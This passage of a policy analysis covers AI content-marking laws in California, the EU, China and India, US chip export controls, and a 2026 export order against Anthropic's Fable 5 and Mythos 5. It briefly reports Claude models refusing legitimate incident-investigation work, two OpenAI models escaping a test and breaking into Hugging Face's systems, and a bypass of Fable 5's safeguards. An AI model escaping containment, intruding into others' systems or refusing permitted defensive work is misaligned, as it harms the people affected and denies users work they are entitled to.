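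In 2023, researchers at Meta and the French institute Inria trained the watermark into the last part of the generator, which converts the model's internal numbers into a picture. As a result, deleting a line of code no longer removed the watermark. The following year, other researchers found that a modest amount of retraining removed it with little loss of image quality. A user could also replace the last part of the generator with an unmarked one from a similar model.

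California's AB 3211, a 2024 bill by Assemblymember Buffy Wicks, would have made this a legal problem. In the version that alarmed users of open models, its main duties were these:

- Developers had to put "imperceptible and maximally indelible" watermarks in everything their systems made, and to publish free software for reading them.
- They could go on offering an older system without watermarks only if they built a detector that recognized its output with 99 per cent accuracy, or proved that the system could not produce deceptive content.
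- Sites that host models could not offer any system that lacked the watermarks.
- Nobody could distribute tools designed to remove watermarks.

Breaches could have cost up to $1 million or 5 per cent of annual worldwide revenue, whichever was greater. Large social networks would also have had to label content by its origin.

Stable Diffusion users warned on Reddit that the bill would outlaw most existing image models in California, along with the sites that hosted them. They were largely right about existing models. The developers of older models had already released them without a lasting mark, and no one can recall the copies. A detector would have had to recognize pictures from every modified version with 99 per cent accuracy, even after cropping and compression. No general image generator could meet the alternative test, because such generators make realistic pictures of things that never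 happened.

The claim that new open models could never comply was weaker. The bill defined "maximally indelible" to mean as difficult to remove as the state of the art allowed, so a developer who trained the best available watermark into the weights might have met the duty even if a skilled user could remove it. Relying on this would have been risky, because 5 per cent of revenue was at stake and a court would have decided what the state of the art was.

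The Assembly had passed AB 3211 by 62 votes to none. A trade group that included Adobe and Microsoft first called it unworkable, but after amendments both companies supported it, as did OpenAI. All three ran services where they could mark AI content themselves. The bill reached the Senate floor, but the session ended on 31 August 2024 without a final vote. Opposition from users of open models may have contributed, although many bills fail this way for lack of time.

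Governor Newsom did sign SB 942, a narrower bill, that September. It applies only to providers whose generators have more than a million monthly users. They must offer a free detection tool and put a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio that is, "to the extent technically feasible", permanent or very difficult to remove. Penalties are $5,000 per violation per day. A university laboratory or hobbyist who publishes a model with a few thousand users has no duties under the law.

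Even SB 942 is poorly suited to open models. A provider that licenses its system to others must require them by contract to keep the disclosure working, and must revoke the licence within 96 hours of learning that someone has disabled it. The Apache 2.0 licence, which covers many open models, is irrevocable, so a large provider that wanted to publish an image model would need a different licence. Even then, it could not make people who had downloaded the model delete their copies.

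In 2025 Wicks revived part of her earlier idea in AB 853, which Newsom signed that October. The law postponed SB 942 until August 2026. From 1 January 2027, it also bars sites where Californians can download a generator's code or weights from knowingly offering a system that doesn't put the disclosures in its output. This rule is a softer version of the clause about hosting sites that alarmed users of open models in 2024.

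Of the cases here, this is the closest to a content rule that grew until it reached open models. It is poor evidence for an enforcement need slope, though, because the extension came before SB 942 took effect, so nobody had yet evaded the law. The legislator who had wanted to cover hosts from the start was still in office a year later, and she succeeded by attaching the clause to the existing law. In Volokh's terms, SB 942 made the next step easier because the definitions, disclosures and penalties were already in place.

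The clause's effect will depend on how "knowingly" is interpreted. A host that waits for complaints might remove a few models, while one that checks everything might remove thousands of older models or block visitors from California, either of which would affect people who have never made a fake image.

The EU's marking duty is closer to the original SB 942. Since August 2026 providers have had to mark AI-made content in a machine-readable form, and systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *The 2026 revision of the AI Act*. The AI Act's open-source exemption does not apply here either. But marks need only be as robust as is technically feasible, allowing for cost, and the EU has no equivalent of California's explicit ban on hosting systems that don't mark their output. Jarovsky puts the maximum fine at €15 million or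 3 per cent of turnover.

### China: permission for the service, freedom for the weights

China controls AI output more strictly than any of these governments, yet its companies publish many of the best open models. Since August 2023, anyone who offers generative AI to the public in mainland China has had to follow rules on lawful content. Services that could influence public opinion must also pass a security assessment and file with the authorities before they launch.

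Under the filing standard, a company may not train on a data source if more than 5 per cent of a sample from it contains illegal or harmful material. The company must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. Testers must put at least 1,000 of them to the model, and at least 90 per cent of its answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of a list of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5 per cent of a list it should answer. This last limit discourages companies from making models that refuse anything that sounds political.

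By March 2025 the authorities had accepted 346 services. The filing process is in practice a licensing system, though the number suggests it is far from a licensing monopoly. It favours developers of large models, because a company that builds on someone else's model must choose one that has been through the process, and can then complete a simpler local registration.

Open models remain available under China's 2023 rules because the filing duty applies only to companies that offer AI to the mainland public. A developer can post weights online and leave the filing to whoever builds a public service on them. Alibaba can run a filed chatbot in China while people abroad download its Qwen models and use them as they like. Some apparently use them to digitally undress people in photographs for customers in Germany and Italy.

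China added labelling rules in September 2025. Services must put visible labels on AI-made content that might mislead people, and hidden labels in the file's metadata. Platforms must check for the hidden labels, and app stores must check that AI apps comply. Nobody may provide tools for removing the labels. A service may give a user an unlabelled file if the user asks for it and accepts responsibility for labelling it, but the service must then keep a record for at least six months. The rules do not cover the publication of model weights.

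China's example shows that strict content rules and open models can coexist, but not that the combination would work in a democracy. The Chinese government can block foreign sites, order companies to remove posts and identify most users, so it can tolerate a gap in enforcement on the models themselves. It also faces few legal barriers to closing that gap. If Uren is right that Beijing intended in 2026 to restrict open models, its reasons had more to do with strategic technology than with content that escaped the filing system.

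### India's two-week licence

In February 2024 Google's Gemini chatbot angered the Indian government with its answer to a question about whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist. On 1 March the information technology ministry told online platforms to get its explicit permission before making "under-tested" or unreliable AI models available to Indian users, and to label the output as possibly unreliable.

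The advisory didn't define "under-tested". Few models come with proof of adequate testing, so a site that hosted open models could have needed permission for every one of them. Investors and AI founders protested at once. Within days a junior minister, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, said the demand applied to large platforms and not to start-ups. On 15 March the ministry replaced the advisory with one that still required labelling but no longer required permission.

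India imposed a licensing requirement about a week after an AI system gave an offensive answer. It had not tried a narrower rule first, so it could not justify the licence by showing that people had evaded one. Officials dropped the requirement almost as quickly, and both steps were easy because neither needed a vote. The requirement might have lasted in a country where the ministry could ignore the technology industry.

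India kept its labelling requirement and made it stricter. Under rules that took effect in February 2026, platforms whose tools make synthetic content must label it, and they must remove some unlawful material within three hours of an order, instead of 36. The rules apply to services and platforms. Over two years, India tightened its control of content without again requiring permission to release a model.

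### Where the duty falls

The table shows who each rule holds responsible and what it requires of a developer who publishes weights but runs no service.

| Rule | Who is responsible | Duty on a developer who only publishes weights |
|---|---|---|
| EU nudification ban | Providers of AI systems, professional users | Include safeguards, if the release counts as a system |
| British child abuse image tools offence | Anyone who makes, holds or supplies the tool | None, unless they made or adapted the model for that purpose |
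| Take It Down Act | People who publish images, platforms | None |
| Minnesota bill (2025) | Owners of sites and programs | Prevent misuse in Minnesota, which they cannot do after release |
| AB 3211 | Developers, hosting sites | Build in a lasting watermark, even for older models |
| SB 942 and AB 853 | Large providers and, from 2027, hosting sites | Usually none directly, but hosts must refuse unmarked systems |
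| Chinese filing and labelling | Public services, platforms, app stores | None |
| Indian advisory of 1 March 2024 | Platforms | None directly, but platforms needed permission |

Making users liable puts almost no pressure on open models, but it also catches the fewest offenders, because each one has to be found. Lawmakers who want to catch more can make distributors liable, and the consequences then depend on what a distributor must know. AB 621 requires a prosecutor to identify a particular deepfake service, so a company can comply by dropping one customer. AB 853 covers a whole category of models, and the host must work out which models belong to it. A cautious host would remove more than the law requires, and a developer whose model it refused would have no regulator to appeal to.

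Liability for tools made for abuse is a fairly stable limit for regulation, because Britain and Tennessee can punish someone for a specially trained file without asking what a general model might do. But an offender can avoid this liability by using a general model instead, which becomes easier as general models improve. The EU's test of foreseeable outcomes closes more of this gap, though it requires every developer of an image generator to prove that its safeguards are good enough.

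A duty on the model itself does the most damage to open models when it continues after release. A court can judge a developer's work at release, but the developer can't control what other people do with the weights later. The words "to the extent technically feasible" in SB 942 and the EU's allowance for open-source releases limit some of these duties to what a developer can do, but AB 3211's test for older models had no such wording.

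Rules for models that are already published deserve as much attention as rules for new ones. A strict rule for future releases gives developers time to adapt, but applying the same rule to old releases removes models that may have nobody left to update them. Small projects suffer most, because a large company can replace its old model with a compliant one, while a volunteer who has moved on will not.

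## US export controls, from chips to models

Most rules on AI content are too new to show how a government responds to years of evasion, but US limits on selling AI chips to China go back to 2022. The Commerce Department can rewrite these limits without a vote in Congress, and it has done so repeatedly, usually to close a gap that Chinese buyers or American sellers had found. In June 2026 it used the same powers against two AI models.

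### One gap after another

Until 2022 the US Commerce Department mostly controlled chip sales based on who the customer was. A company needed a licence to sell to the Chinese military or to firms on a blacklist called the Entity List. Officials thought civilian buyers could pass the chips on to the military, so on 7 October 2022 the department began requiring a licence to send the most powerful AI chips to anyone in China.

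The rule covered chips that were both fast and well connected. It measured speed by multiplying a chip's operations per second, in trillions, by the number of bits in each operation, and set the limit at 4,800. Nvidia's A100 did 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives 312 × 16 = 4,992. It also exchanged data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second, exactly the limit for connections. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, which was as fast as the A100 but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes a second and so needed no licence. It later made a similar version of its newer H100, called the H800.

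Chinese engineers worked around the slower connections. *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors*, from the law and economics research centre ICLE, describes how DeepSeek set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each H800 to manage traffic between chips. DeepSeek published the weights of the resulting model, R1, in January 2025.

By then the department had closed that gap. In October 2023 it dropped connection speed from the test, which brought the A800 and H800 under the controls. It added a measure of speed per square millimetre to stop buyers from getting the same power by combining many small chips. It also extended the licence requirement to more than 40 other countries and to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. Nvidia designed another chip for China, the H20, which scored 2,368, just under one of the new limits, 2,400.

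The next gap in the controls was China's own chip production. In 2023 the Chinese company Huawei alarmed US officials with a phone that used an advanced chip made in China. In December 2024 the Commerce Department restricted sales of the fast memory that AI chips need, and claimed authority over more of the chipmaking machines that foreign companies build with American technology. An analyst quoted by ICLE said the new provisions could cover the chipmaking equipment of every company on Earth.

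In January 2025, days before President Biden left office, the Commerce Department issued the AI diffusion rule. Officials worried about chips reaching China through third countries and about Chinese firms renting computers abroad. The rule required licences to export advanced chips to almost every country, with easier terms for 18 allies and caps for most other countries. It also introduced the first US export controls on model weights, but only for closed models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

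The department exempted open models because it judged that their benefits outweighed the risks for the time being. A closed model needed a licence only if it was more powerful than the best open one, so progress in open models would have freed more closed models from control.

In May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, the Trump administration said it would rescind the rule and not enforce it, because the rule "would have stifled American innovation". Four months earlier, the US had adopted the rule, which required licenses for chips worldwide and for closed weights.

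The limits on China also loosened. The department began requiring a licence for the H20 in April 2025 but relented in July. In December Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers in return for a quarter of the revenue. The H200's performance score is more than three times the 2023 limit.

On 16 November 2026 the department tightened the rules again. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that the new rule increases scrutiny of sales to third-party data centres and requires licences for five more countries. The chairman of the House committee on China welcomed the end of a loophole that had let Chinese firms use American chips remotely (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026). The abandoned diffusion rule was meant to close this gap, among others.

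These rules are good evidence that an enforcement gap can lead a government to widen a restriction. But each extension put the new duty on a business that the government could find, such as a chip designer, a toolmaker or the owner of a data centre. None restricted people who run AI models on their own machines. The gap also remained throughout 2025, yet a president who wanted more trade loosened the rules.

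### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was only for selected organizations that defend computer systems. A week earlier, Trump had signed an executive order that set up a voluntary scheme for AI companies to work with the government on new releases.

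At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received an "is informed" letter from the Commerce Department. The department uses these letters to tell a company privately that it needs an export licence, effective immediately, without publishing a draft rule or taking comments. The licence requirement covered every foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. The company could not sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone that day.

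The department acted after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. David Sacks, a Trump adviser, said the method made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). Anthropic replied that the method had exposed only minor, already known software flaws, and argued that no company could release a new model if the government applied the same standard to everyone (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026).

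Anthropic later tested other models on the same tasks and reported the results in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 had written code to exploit one of the flaws, and every other model tested could do the same, including Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7. Moonshot is a Chinese company known for its open models. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but if it is right, the government had switched off one model while others with the same ability remained available, including in China.

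The government may have had other reasons. The Pentagon had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in March, after the company refused to let it use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to drop the company. Rozenshtein adds that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. According to another report, from a single source, the government issued the order because it feared a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos.

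Dean Ball, who had briefly worked for the Trump administration, pointed out that the administration favoured selling advanced AI chips to China while its order barred the British from the best American models (Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). Others thought Anthropic had brought the order on itself. The security researcher Peter Girnus wrote that "if you describe your product as a munition in every press release", a government will eventually believe you.

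### Is using a model an export?

The weights of Fable 5 never left Anthropic's computers; users abroad sent questions and received answers. The Commerce Department's case depended on treating this exchange as an export, but three of its own published opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, suggested that remote use of software does not count as an export. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) also notes that Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access. The House had passed it in January, which suggests that legislators did not think the department already had that power.

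The letter relied partly on a regulation about military intelligence services in a few countries, including China and Russia. That is a weak basis for cutting off everyone from Britain or Canada. The letter also cited a law that allows temporary controls on new technologies essential to national security.

The government's best argument was probably that using a model can amount to copying it. In distillation, a developer sends a strong model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that the possibility of distillation alone should not make every answer an export. It notes that a skilled person can slowly reconstruct an ordinary program's source code from the version a computer runs, yet the export rules do not treat showing a foreigner that version as releasing the source code.

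Another argument is that some of the models' answers are controlled technology because they contain information needed to make cyber weapons. Rozenshtein thinks export law gave the government a plausible framework, though the case for stopping all foreign use depended on Anthropic's filters being inadequate. The Harvard essay objects that the letter restricted the models and did not mention particular answers.

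Legion LegalTech, a small legal software company in San Jose, sued the US government on 23 June. Its developers included Canadians working from Canada, and it called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential" (The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026)). It argued that the department had exceeded its powers, and that Fable's output counts as "informational materials", which a separate law shields from presidential sanctions. The government lifted the controls a week later, which ended the harm Legion had complained of and probably any need for the court to decide whether using a model is an export.

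### How access returned

On 26 June the department exempted certain "trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, along with their foreign staff and Anthropic's. The exemption let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use the model, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). It did not help users of Fable 5, such as Legion.

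On the same day, OpenAI released its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners whose names it had given to the government. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the government had asked for this. OpenAI called it a short-term step.

The department lifted the controls on both Anthropic models on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available again the next day. Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's method more than 99 per cent of the time but also rejected more harmless coding requests. It also promised to give the government early access to major new models and their safeguards, share information on misuse, and set aside staff and computing for joint research.

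No statute required any of this, and the scheme in the June executive order was voluntary. But companies had strong reasons to volunteer after the government had shown that it could switch off a product overnight, and Bove notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. For a few weeks, the two leading American developers released their best models first to organizations that the government had approved or knew by name. This arrangement came closer to licensing than anything the content rules have produced, and it applied only to closed models.

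Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) warns that such letters often precede broader public rules. This happened with chips, when a letter to Nvidia in August 2022 came six weeks before that October's general rule. The June letter has so far led mainly to promises and a plan for a shared industry standard.

Much depends on which test the department applies in the next case. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, contrasts two. Under the first, a model qualifies for controls only if it adds to what an adversary could already do with other tools, so controls would be rare. Under the second, a model needs only to have a sensitive ability, and almost every leading model has one. Hoefer thinks officials will drift towards the second test because it is easier to apply. This is Volokh's point about middle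 positions that are too hard to administer, although here officials would never have chosen the middle position.

The choice of test also determines whether a closed model can be restricted when an open model is just as capable. The diffusion rule used something like the narrow test, since it exempted closed models that were no better than the best open one. Under the broad test, a government could restrict a closed model even if anyone could download an equally capable open model. Companies that make closed models would then have a grievance against open models and a reason to ask for equal treatment.

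### Kimi K3 and the talk of a ban

Pressure on Chinese open models began before the June order. In January 2025, days after DeepSeek released R1, Senator Hawley introduced a bill to bar imports of Chinese AI. Critics said it could have sent an American who downloaded R1 to prison for up to 20 years. The bill did not advance.

The debate then moved to distillation, which is partly another way around the chip limits because it takes much less computing than training a model from scratch. In April 2026 Representative Bill Huizenga drafted a bill that would have the government identify Chinese and Russian organizations that improperly copy American models through distillation and consider sanctions against them (Bloomberg's *US House to Weigh Penalties on AI Model Copying by Chinese Firms* (2026)). In June Anthropic told a Senate committee that Alibaba had carried out the largest distillation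 operation it had seen.

In July Moonshot AI presented Kimi K3, an open model with 2.8 trillion weights that came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost. Some officials considered stopping American companies from using Chinese open models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government could sanction foreign developers that were "stealing from our great companies". Some officials suspected Moonshot of distilling Fable 5, which had been available for three days in June and then not again until 1 July. People who spoke to Masnick didn't see how Moonshot could have done it in so little time. Their doubts don't rule out that Moonshot distilled older Claude models.

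Businesses that use open models objected quickly. The start-up investor Y Combinator and 178 founders and companies signed a letter on 22 July, citing a survey in which nearly half of the founders who answered used open models in their products. The letter from Nvidia, Microsoft and others, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), followed two days later. It admits that open weights carry distinct risks, but argues that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure.

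The June order had made that last argument easier to believe, because it had cut off an American law-software company and the British government's AI testers on the same evening. In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) thought it reasonable to worry about limits on open models after what had happened to Fable 5. The argument also gained support that month when two OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Claude models refused much of the work of investigating the break-in because their safeguards treated studying an attack like launching one, so Hugging Face used a version of a Chinese open model, GLM-5.2 (Brookings, *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership*, 2026).

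OpenAI and Google did not sign at first but joined within days. In an Atlantic Council article opposing a ban, JP Schnapper-Casteras recalls that an OpenAI strategist had recently warned of "full AI communism". Anthropic never signed, and Sacks accused it of using safety to protect its business, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*.

### Amodei's three measures and Masnick's reply

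Amodei's post rests mainly on the fear that an authoritarian government, most likely China's, will build the most powerful AI and use it to dominate other countries or repress its own people. Open weights hardly matter to that fear, since the most dangerous model might be one that China trained in secret and gave only to its army. He also fears, to a lesser degree, that somebody will misuse a powerful model, open or closed, for a cyberattack or a biological weapon.

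He proposed that the United States keep advanced chips and chipmaking machines from China and act against smuggling. He also called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, which in his view brings Chinese developers to within a few months of the American frontier, and for mandatory safety testing, with an exemption for less capable models built by start-ups and universities. He agreed with the open letter that open models help competition and give customers control, but doubted that they favour defenders. He wrote that a capable model might help someone weaponize a virus quickly, while a vaccine campaign takes years even in the best case.

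Masnick thought these measures came close to a ban. He questioned why distillation was included, since a safety test would catch a dangerous model however it was trained, and concluded that including it would only hurt cheaper competitors. He also expected mandatory testing to become paperwork that only the largest companies could afford.

Amodei can defend the measure against distillation because it addresses his fear of Chinese state power, which a safety test would not. But this makes it a measure of national rivalry, and Masnick is right that some of the harm would fall on open models. The best open models are Chinese, and their developers are short of chips and benefit from distillation. In a joint report in November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that no American open model could match them at the price and performance that customers wanted. If the measures worked,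 American users would have weaker open models for some years, even though no law banned open models.

That is still much less restrictive than a ban. Americans could keep using every Chinese model already published, and American companies could publish their own models. The open letter's signatories also accept that unlawful copying of closed models calls for "targeted legal and commercial frameworks", so they and Amodei disagree less about distillation than Masnick's reply suggests. Testing could still amount to a ban, depending on the requirements for passing.

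### What Washington did instead

By mid-October the government had neither banned Chinese open models nor put their developers on the Entity List over distillation. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes milder steps, including limits on government purchases and support for American open models. Companies also defended themselves against distillation. Anthropic, for instance, stopped users from editing the record of a conversation; such edits had helped distillers extract the model's reasoning.

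That month the government ordered its civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI. Private companies could still use the models. China's commerce ministry called the order an abuse of national security (Xinhua's *China firmly opposes US sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026)).

The House committee's report gives some reason to expect more. Its foreword compares Chinese models with network equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which small American carriers kept buying after a 2012 warning because it was cheap and worked. In 2018 Congress barred federal agencies from buying the equipment, and in 2022 regulators stopped approving new models for sale to anyone. Congress also had to spend billions of dollars replacing what carriers had installed. In that case a limit on government purchases did lead to a general ban on new products. The motive was fear of China, and no safety rule was involved.

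The committee also found that much of the use of Chinese models is hard to track, and it headed one group of recommendations "Know What Is Running". An inventory of the models in use is a sensible way to find security flaws, but like a gun register, it would also make a later order to remove the models much easier to carry out.

### Motives and the five questions

The table shows what seems to have driven each step and what it meant for open models.

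| Step | Main motives | Effect on open models |
|---|---|---|
| Chip limits, 2022–2024 | Military rivalry with China | None directly, but Chinese developers had fewer or slower chips |
| Diffusion rule, January 2025 | Keeping a lead over China, with some concern about misuse | Exempt |
| End of the diffusion rule, May 2025 | Trade and relations with other countries | None |
| Order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Fear of cyberattacks, perhaps hostility to Anthropic | None |
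| Limit on federal use of Chinese AI, October 2026 | Security and rivalry | Federal civilian agencies must stop using Chinese ones |
| Remote access rule, November 2026 | Rivalry with China | Chinese developers find it harder to rent American chips |

The June order came closest to a safety measure, since its stated purpose was to keep a dangerous ability from people who might misuse it. But it applied only to foreigners. If Anthropic had been able to verify users' nationality, the order would not have stopped an American from using the same bypass for the same attack.

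| Question | Chip limits | Order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Chinese open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was there a visible enforcement gap? | Yes: modified chips, third countries, rented computers | Disputed: one way round the safeguards | Yes: distillation offset some of the chip limits |
| Would a broader rule close it? | Partly: smuggling and Chinese production remain | Hardly: other models had the same ability | Hardly: a ban on American use would not stop distillation |
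| Did a pivotal group prefer a broader rule to a leaky one? | Nobody voted | Nobody voted | No sign of one: OpenAI and Google joined the other side |
| Was there a barrier or organized opposition? | Some: Nvidia and foreign governments | Some: doubtful legal powers, one customer's lawsuit | Strong: a broad coalition of companies |
| Was extension easier than repeal? | No: the department did both without a vote | No: one letter imposed it and another decision ended it | Perhaps: officials can act without Congress |

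The executive branch may not need Congress to restrict Chinese models. In 2024 the Commerce Department used its powers over foreign technology to ban sales of software from the Russian security company Kaspersky. But published weights have better legal protection than Fable 5 did. Export rules exempt published software, and the law on "informational materials" that Legion cited fits a file anyone may read better than it fits a private service. In 2020 federal judges relied partly on that law when they blocked President Trump's first attempt to ban the video app TikTok. In 2024 Congress passed a statute against TikTok with large majorities in both parties, and the Supreme Court upheld it.

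## Laws and bills on the most capable models

The export order against Anthropic rested on statutes that Congress had written for other purposes. Since 2023 governments have also drafted rules specifically for the most capable AI, which lawmakers usually call frontier models. The American rules became stricter until 2024 and then milder until the spring of 2026, which suggests that such rules don't naturally grow. Since July 2026 members of Congress have proposed much stricter rules, but Congress has passed none of them.

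### From reports to a veto

In October 2023 President Biden ordered companies to tell the government about any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, including its test results and how they protected its weights. The order gave nobody the power to stop a release. Its only request on open models was for a study, which became the NTIA report. The Commerce Department proposed making the reports quarterly but never finished the rule, and Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term.

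The EU's AI Act goes further. Since August 2025, companies that offer a general-purpose model in the EU have had to document it, follow copyright law and summarize their training data. Developers of free, open models can skip most of the documentation unless the model poses a "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Developers of any model with systemic risk must also notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, which is below the threshold, but the Commission can change the threshold unless Parliament or the member states object. Since August 2026, the Commission has also been able to order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

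California's SB 1047 covered models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Developers had to write a safety plan, hire an auditor every year, and be able to shut the model down. They could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass deaths from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. The shutdown duty applied only to copies the developer controlled, so a developer who had published weights could meet it.

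The bill was also harder on open models because the original developer stayed responsible for modified versions unless someone else had spent at least $10 million on the retraining. Lermen and colleagues removed a model's safeguards for under $200, so the original developer would have remained responsible for almost every version stripped of its safeguards. Nick Moran's complaint under Aaronson's post was therefore accurate about who carried the responsibility. But the bill required reasonable care, so a developer could have defended itself by showing that it had tested what the model could do without its safeguards and had found little danger.

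Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialized ones might be just as dangerous.

### Two lighter laws

Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, and in September 2025 he signed a milder law, SB 53. It keeps the threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations but drops the ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk. Developers must publish a report on each new frontier model and tell the state about serious safety incidents. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and can be fined up to $1 million for breaking it. The law counts publishing a model's weights as one way of deploying it and adds no extra duties for doing so. A state agency may recommend new definitions, but only the legislature can adopt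 them.

New York also scaled back its RAISE Act. The version that passed in June 2025 covered companies that spent at least $100 million on training. According to *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many* (Salib, 2025), it required them to publish a safety plan and take appropriate precautions against disasters that killed over 100 people or did over $1 billion in damage, with penalties of $10 million to $30 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to rewrite it along the lines of SB 53. The rewritten law, which takes effect in January 2027, has lower penalties and no ban on release.

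Peter Salib, a law professor who is generally sceptical of AI regulation, wrote his article to persuade like-minded critics to accept these laws. He thought the similarity between SB 1047 and RAISE showed that legislators had little interest in harsh rules, and California and New York did both adopt weaker versions in 2025. He also expected no federal action on AI safety for years, but that prediction proved wrong after about a year.

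### Would regulators want more regulation?

Dean Ball objected to the staff that SB 1047 would create. An early version of the bill would have set up a Frontier Model Division, a new state office funded by fees from AI companies. In a reply under his post on the bill in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, Ball apparently complained of "people who do nothing but work on regulating advanced AI models all day". Interest groups would bring these regulators problems to solve. For instance, a teachers' union that feared AI tutors could ask them whether the models were biased or followed the state curriculum. If catastrophes never came, the staff would still need something to do. Ball preferred to leave narrow cases to the attorney general, who has other work.

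Ball's prediction fits the bill he was reading better than the one that reached Newsom. In August 2024 legislators replaced the division with a nine-member board, including one seat for the open-source community, that would approve changes to the computing threshold. Only the legislature could have changed the $100 million minimum, so the board could not have extended the bill to small developers. SB 53 created no special regulator. New York did create one, an office in its Department of Financial Services, and it will be the first American test of Ball's prediction.

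One reader answered that a modest rule might prevent a much worse one, because if a scandal broke and no agency existed, politicians would write a new law in a panic. Another pointed out that technology companies also lobby and could press a regulator to do nothing. Ball agreed that this was a danger. He called it regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the companies it oversees, and thought it just as bad for competition.

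Later events fit the first reader's view better. When AI agents broke into outside systems in July 2026, no federal agency was responsible for regulating frontier models. Within days, members of Congress had introduced two bills that would let the government suspend or shut down a model. Salib adds that SB 1047 and RAISE gave the government little authority that an ambitious official could expand, because companies chose their own precautions.

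### The White House and the voluntary review

The Trump administration at first tried to remove AI rules. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* traces this policy through the AI Action Plan of July 2025, an executive order that December, and recommendations to Congress in March 2026. After models appeared that were unusually good at hacking, beginning with Anthropic's Mythos, some officials started to talk of an "FDA for AI", a reference to the agency that approves medicines.

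Trump was due to sign an AI order on 21 May 2026 but refused a few hours beforehand, reportedly because David Sacks had raised concerns (BGR, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order*, 2026). On 2 June he signed a reduced version, Executive Order 14409 (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). Under the order, the NSA uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered". Developers can choose whether to let the government examine a covered model for up to 30 days before they give it to other trusted partners.

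Section 3(c) says that nothing in the section authorizes compulsory licensing or "preclearance" for developing, publishing, releasing or distributing models. According to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, the rejected May draft had the same safeguard. The clause is the clearest protection for open models in any of these American texts, but it limits only what that section authorizes. Ten days later the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement on Anthropic under export law, which the clause did not cover.

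Lawyers noticed that the voluntary scheme could easily become compulsory. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes the classified tests and the review period as substantial new machinery. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) write in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* that the framework could be a foundation for more federal oversight. This would be a cost-lowering slope of the kind Volokh described, because making the tests compulsory costs much less once the government has built them and trained people to run them.

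### The FRONTIER Act

On 4 June, two days after Trump signed the order, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have barred states from regulating AI development for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* lists its main duties as transparency, incident reporting, whistleblower protection, and checks by outside organizations. Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would support a bill that overrode state laws. According to LawAI, a legal research group, Trahan wrote that Mythos's hacking ability had persuaded her to support one.

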